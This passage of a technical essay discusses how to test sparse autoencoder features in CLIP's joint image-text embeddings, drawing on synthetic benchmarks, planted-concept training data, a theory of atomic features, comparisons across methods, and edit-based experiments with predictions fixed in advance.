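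Rankings on the benchmark also depend on how researchers train and score the autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka recovered features better than BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues used their own settings and a different recovery score, and found the opposite. With 100 active features, Matryoshka scored 0.38 and BatchTopK scored 0.49. A planted test for CLIP should therefore use exactly the same settings as the CLIP experiment it checks.

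*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to test the scores themselves. It includes random autoencoders, one with shuffled directions, and a perfect one built from the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. The same check could be run on planted image–text data. A score for "sharing" that doesn't rank the true dictionary above the random ones is no use for choosing between dictionaries of CLIP.

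The standard version of SynthSAEBench has only one kind of input, and the constant vector it adds is less than 2% of a typical vector's length, compared with about 69% for the mean of CLIP's image embeddings. To test the modality split, the benchmark would need a second modality and a large gap between the two, though its software lets users change any part of the data.

### Planting concepts in the training data

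Testing an autoencoder on planted vectors shows whether it works, but not how contrastive training arranges concepts. Studying that arrangement requires an encoder trained on image-caption pairs with known contents. *SynthCLIP* (2024) provides much of the method. It starts from a list of concepts, uses a language model to write captions about them and an image generator to illustrate the captions, then trains CLIP in the usual way on the resulting pairs.

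A list of concepts tells researchers what is in each picture, but not which direction the encoder gives it. If concepts occur independently and add up linearly, a simple average recovers the direction without an autoencoder:

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid i \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid i \text{ absent}] = \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid z_i > 0]\;\phi_i$$

Subtracting the embeddings of two images that differ only in concept $i$ cancels the offset common to all image embeddings and the contributions of the other concepts, which leaves an estimate of the concept's image direction. Doing the same with captions gives an estimate of its text direction, $\psi_i$. The cosine between the two estimates shows whether images and text share one direction for the concept or use separate ones. Both estimates can then be compared with the features that an autoencoder learns from the same embeddings.

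Estimating a concept's direction from images and from captions requires enough examples of each. Suppose the concept adds a component of length 0.2 and the embeddings otherwise vary as much as CLIP's do. By a rough calculation, the average over 50 images has a cosine of about 0.89 with the true direction. If captions are equally noisy, the image and text estimates would have a cosine of only about 0.79 with each other, even if the true direction were perfectly shared. With 1,000 images and 1,000 captions, that cosine would be about 0.99.

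The harder requirement is that concepts occur independently of one another. A language model asked for a caption about a surfboard will probably mention the sea, and an image generator may add a beach even if the caption doesn't mention one. A better design would choose random combinations of concepts, then check that the finished pictures match them. No published study seems to have trained a sparse autoencoder on an encoder trained with such data. The results would apply directly only to that encoder, but because the true concepts would be known, they would show whether the contrastive loss tends to give a concept one direction or two.

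### Larger dictionaries and the theory of atomic features

Autoencoders of different sizes often find different features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that this variation is compatible with a fixed set of true features, which it calls atoms. It proves that a dictionary too small to hold every atom can still recover the most common ones, provided the number of active features is right. A larger dictionary should keep those and add rarer ones.

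The condition for recovering atom $i$ in a dictionary of $m$ directions is

$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that atom $i$ is active, the atoms are in order from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the activity of all the atoms that don't fit. This guarantee can be weak. In SynthSAEBench, 12,288 features don't fit, and each is active with a probability of at least 0.0005, so the sum is at least 6. No feature there has a probability above 0.4. The theorem would guarantee nothing unless $C$ were below about 0.07. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than the theorem promises.

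The researchers tested the theory on text embeddings from two large models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the figure was at most 15% and usually about 1%. This is good evidence that covariance alone does not explain the features, though the researchers did not train autoencoders on Gaussian data for comparison.

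The theory also offers an explanation of splitting that may apply to images and captions. In a Gemini dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to nearly all the tested words beginning with "a". With 2,048 features, its closest counterpart missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". Each of these groups had its own feature, whose direction mixed the general "a" direction with one for the prefix. With 131,072 features, the general feature returned. "Banana in a photograph" could be a similar mixture of a banana direction and an image direction. If so, the shared banana feature should return in a large enough dictionary, which should not happen if CLIP really has two banana directions.

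The number of active features matters as well as dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues let the small dictionaries use as many active features as the largest ones, the temporary loss of the general feature no longer occurred. An experiment on CLIP should therefore vary both.

It should also centre the embeddings, because the theory's uniqueness theorem doesn't cover the modality gap. The theorem requires every combination of atoms, up to the maximum number active at once, to occur with enough variation in the atoms' strengths. The gap fails both requirements, because no embedding contains both the image offset and the caption offset, and each offset is constant. The split dictionary in the banana example can therefore be exact with fewer active features than the shared one, which the theorem would otherwise rule out.

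Peng and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, but Gemini Embedding 2 also accepts images, and they report that some colour features learned from text respond to images too. CLIP could be tested in a similar way, by training an autoencoder on centred captions and then applying it to centred images. If captions and images share a direction for surfboards, the surfboard feature should respond to photographs of surfboards about as reliably as to captions about them. If they use two directions 60 degrees apart, the response to photographs should be roughly half as strong. The existing result covers too few colours to decide between these possibilities.

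### Agreement between unlike methods

Two autoencoders of the same type can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of real structure than agreement between methods with different assumptions. For joint embeddings, one could compare an autoencoder's directions with those of SpLiCE, which come from words, and with directions estimated from COCO's object labels. A regression that uses all the labels at once would partly separate the direction for surfboards from those for people and boats, which often appear in the same pictures.

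The label-based method can also distinguish the hypotheses. If the cosine between its image and text directions is near 0.5, as Lee and colleagues found with autoencoders, separate directions for images and text become more likely. A cosine close to 1 would suggest that their autoencoders had mixed other concepts into the features. But COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, so unlabelled things such as grass and sky could still distort both methods in the same way. SpLiCE can't test this because it assumes that images and text share directions.

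Researchers have made only partial comparisons of this kind. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared Semi-NMF with autoencoders on joint embeddings to choose a method, not to find out which concepts every method finds.

### Predicting the effect of an edit in advance

Changing the inputs is a better test than changing a finished embedding, where simple arithmetic determines the result. For example, one can remove a surfboard from a photograph, replace "surfboard" with another word in the caption, and measure how far and in which direction each embedding moves. Constant offsets cancel in these before-and-after comparisons, which don't require an autoencoder.

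If images and captions share a direction for each concept, their embeddings should move in nearly the same direction when averaged over many edits. If each concept has one direction for images and another for captions, the average movements should differ by a consistent angle, about 60 degrees if Lee and colleagues' average is right. If concepts have no stable directions, removing surfboards from different photographs should move the embeddings in largely unrelated ways. Klotz and colleagues' edited COCO pictures would be suitable, so the main extra work would be editing the captions. Imperfect edits would make the movements look less similar than they are, so the experiment needs a baseline from two different edits of the same picture.

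The same edits can test an autoencoder. Before embedding the edited inputs, researchers would write down which features should switch off, which should stay the same, and what result would count as failure. Li did something similar inside image encoders. Li required matched features to pass more often than controls by a margin of

$$\min\{0.1,\ (1-q)/2\}$$

where $q$ is the controls' pass rate. The margin is 10 percentage points if no control passes, and 5 if 90% do. The matched features met this requirement in all three settings.

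Li's other two preset comparisons were less successful. In one, Li checked whether the full test at the encoder's output was clearly more consistent than a prediction from the features' directions. This held in only one setting, by a single pair out of 2,560, and failed there on new images. In the other, Li checked whether features that passed kept the same names in another training run, but COCO's object labels covered too few features to tell. In a study of joint embeddings, researchers should check that the labels cover enough features before they fix their predictions. No such study with predictions fixed in advance seems to exist yet for image–text embeddings.
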